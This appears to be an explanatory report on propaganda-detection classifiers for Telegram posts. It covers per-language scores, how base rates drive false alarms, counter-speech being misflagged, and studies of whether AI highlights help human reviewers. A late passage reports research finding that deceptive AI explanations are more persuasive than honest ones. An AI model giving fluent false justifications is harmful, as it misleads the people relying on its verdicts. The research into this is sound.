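| Loaded language | 0.42 (37) | 0.59 (44) | 0.17 (63) |
| Name calling | 0.68 (38) | 0.27 (11) | 0.27 (22) |
| Doubt | 0.53 (62) | 0.22 (26) | 0.15 (20) |
| Appeal to values | 0 (8) | 0.61 (19) | 0.27 (18) |
| Appeal to fear | 0.40 (13) | 0.41 (32) | 0 (12) |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.11 (10) | 0 (2) | 0.26 (36) |
| Straw man | 0.29 (10) | 0 (6) | 0 (10) |
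| Whataboutism | 0.17 (8) | 0 (3) | 0 (5) |
| Average of all 25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The Russian posts are the closest to the UNLP data, but scores were lowest on them. Even for loaded language, the Russian classifier did worse than always answering "yes", which would score 0.22. Piskorski and colleagues suggest the reason may be a lack of training data, since they had about 1,100 training sentences for Russian and about 3,000 for each of the other languages.

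That can't be the whole explanation, because five general-purpose models with no training on the corpus all did worst on Russian when sorting sentences into six broad categories. Their F1 was 0.25 to 0.28 on Russian, compared with 0.32 to 0.40 in the other two languages. Short Telegram posts may give a model less context, or the Russian labels may be less consistent.

The techniques that are harder to detect are mostly the same as in the Ukrainian data. Detectors do poorly on straw man and whataboutism in all three languages, partly because there are few examples. Annotators also found these techniques difficult. Training on another language does not reliably make up for scarce data, since training on English made one model worse at marking Arabic text.

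### False alarms in a monitoring feed

A feed that includes football results, weather reports and air-raid alerts would probably contain a much smaller share of manipulative posts than the 68% in the competition. This matters because a detector's precision depends on that share. Take an invented detector that flags 80% of manipulative posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 28% of 10,000 posts are manipulative, which is the share of propaganda in the English half of ProBel, then

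correct flags = 0.8 × 2,800 = 2,240

false alarms = 0.1 × 7,200 = 720

precision = 2,240 / (2,240 + 720) = 76%

The same detector gives very different results on other feeds:

| Manipulative posts in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 (68%) | 5,440 | 320 | 1,360 | 94% |
| 2,800 (28%) | 2,240 | 720 | 560 | 76% |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 980 | 40 | 14% |

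If 2% of posts are manipulative, reviewers would have to read 1,140 flagged posts to find 160 manipulative ones. At two minutes a post, that takes 38 hours, or about 14 minutes per manipulative post found, compared with 100 minutes if they read posts at random. The detector is useful for choosing what to read, even though six out of seven flags are wrong. A platform that automatically deleted everything it flagged would remove 980 harmless posts along with the 160 manipulative ones.

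To reach 76% precision on this feed, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of harmless posts instead of 10%. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulative posts. Reviewers who see only flagged posts cannot tell how many were missed. They could estimate the number by also reading a random sample of unflagged posts, but a sample of 500 would contain only about two of the 40 missed posts.

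If one marked phrase is enough to flag a post, longer harmless posts are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being wrongly marked and the errors are independent, a harmless post of ten sentences has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% chance of being flagged.

Confidence scores shown beside each flag can mislead reviewers for the same reason that precision figures can. Suppose a detector's probabilities are accurate on a feed where 68% of posts are manipulative, and it gives one post a 90% probability of being manipulative. The odds for that post are 9 to 1, about 4.2 times the odds of 2.1 to 1 for an average post in that feed. On a feed where only 2% of posts are manipulative, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:49 to about 1:12, a probability of 8%. A monitoring team therefore has to readjust both the cut-offs and the displayed confidence scores using labelled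 posts from its own feed.

### Quotation, coordination and intent

Suppose one channel writes "The corrupt regime has sold our grain", and another replies, "The claim that 'the corrupt regime has sold our grain' is false, and the port's records show the grain is still there". Both posts contain the same loaded phrase, but only the first uses it to persuade. The second is counter-speech, which repeats a claim to refute it.

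A detector that processes the whole post could learn the difference if its training data included enough labelled rebuttals. None of the leading UNLP teams reported a separate score for such posts, so we can't tell from the 0.64 how well their systems handle them. Other detectors have wrongly flagged text that only reports someone else's words. GPT-4 flagged a Wikipedia sentence that reported an insult from an advertisement, and a propaganda classifier flagged a news report of what football fans had called a goalkeeper.

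If a feed contains 100 rebuttals and the detector flags them as often as the manipulative posts they quote, reviewers get 80 more false alarms, and automatic deletion would remove most of the rebuttals. Researchers could measure this by pairing manipulative posts with rebuttals that quote them, and reporting the false-alarm rate on the rebuttals separately.

A flag is also poor evidence that several accounts are secretly working together. Akhynko and colleagues point out that the systems had only the text of each post, without the user's history or any engagement figures. The systems could flag posts by forty people who are independently angry about a missile strike, and miss forty channels under one owner that publish the same neutral sentence within a minute. Investigators need posting times, account histories and copies of the same text to tell these cases apart, though marked phrases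 could help them find posts to compare.

Intent is just as hard to establish. Akhynko and colleagues define manipulative narratives as an intentional use of language, but a grieving relative and a paid propagandist may choose the same words. Knowing which side a post comes from doesn't establish intent either. *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (2023) concludes that propaganda can't be entirely separated from neutral news about the war, because news from both sides may contain propaganda.

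### Do highlights help readers?

Reviewers and ordinary readers need to read critically enough to reject a wrong mark. Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, designed ClarifAI to move readers from quick, intuitive thinking to slower analysis. The tool uses language models to find and explain propaganda in news articles. In an online experiment, readers who used it read more critically, and Zavolokina and colleagues stress the value of the explanations.

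Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested whether the benefit lasts. They built a browser extension in which GPT-4o highlights phrases that use any of 14 propaganda techniques, and divided 506 people into five groups. One group got no help and another read a list of the techniques. The other three read an article with highlights, plus explanations, background information or both.

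People using the extension reported more critical thinking than people with no help, but the two groups had read different articles, which weakens the comparison. When everyone read the same article without the extension, the groups no longer differed significantly, and there was no benefit a week later. People who had used the extension felt more aware of propaganda but were no better at identifying propagandistic statements.

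Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had a better result in *Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda*. People who were shown passages marked by an AI, along with guidance on how to analyse them, became better at identifying propaganda and its techniques. This intervention was designed as training, which may explain the difference. It worked equally well whether the researchers attributed the marks to experts or to AI. That is encouraging if the marks are right, but it also suggests that readers don't automatically treat a machine's marks with more caution.

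Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested how people respond when an AI wrongly rates the truthfulness of news. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI. Two of the eight ratings were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the rating. A second also saw highlights of evidence and emotional language, with a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation instead. The highlights were probably better than a real detector's because the researchers made them by hand.

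With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while journalists' rose only from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers who saw written explanations did almost as well as journalists. Those who saw highlights remained significantly less accurate than journalists, although each group had only eight to ten journalists. Yet both highlights and explanations increased crowdworkers' trust in the system. Crowdworkers and journalists both agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong, but crowdworkers still followed its wrong ratings more often.

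Explanations can also make a wrong verdict more believable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged news headlines or trivia and saw an AI's verdict, with or without reasons. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. A propaganda detector isn't designed to deceive, but a language model can also write a fluent reason for a false alarm.

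Human review would be much less useful if reviewers trusted the detector too much. In the feed with 160 correct flags and 980 false alarms, reviewers who confirm 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false alarms end up with 144 manipulative posts and 98 harmless ones, a precision of 60%. If they trust the highlights too much and confirm half of the false alarms, the same 144 manipulative posts come with 490 harmless ones, and precision falls to 23%. A monitoring team could check for this as Schmitt and colleagues did, by adding some deliberately wrong flags to the queue and counting how many the reviewers accept.
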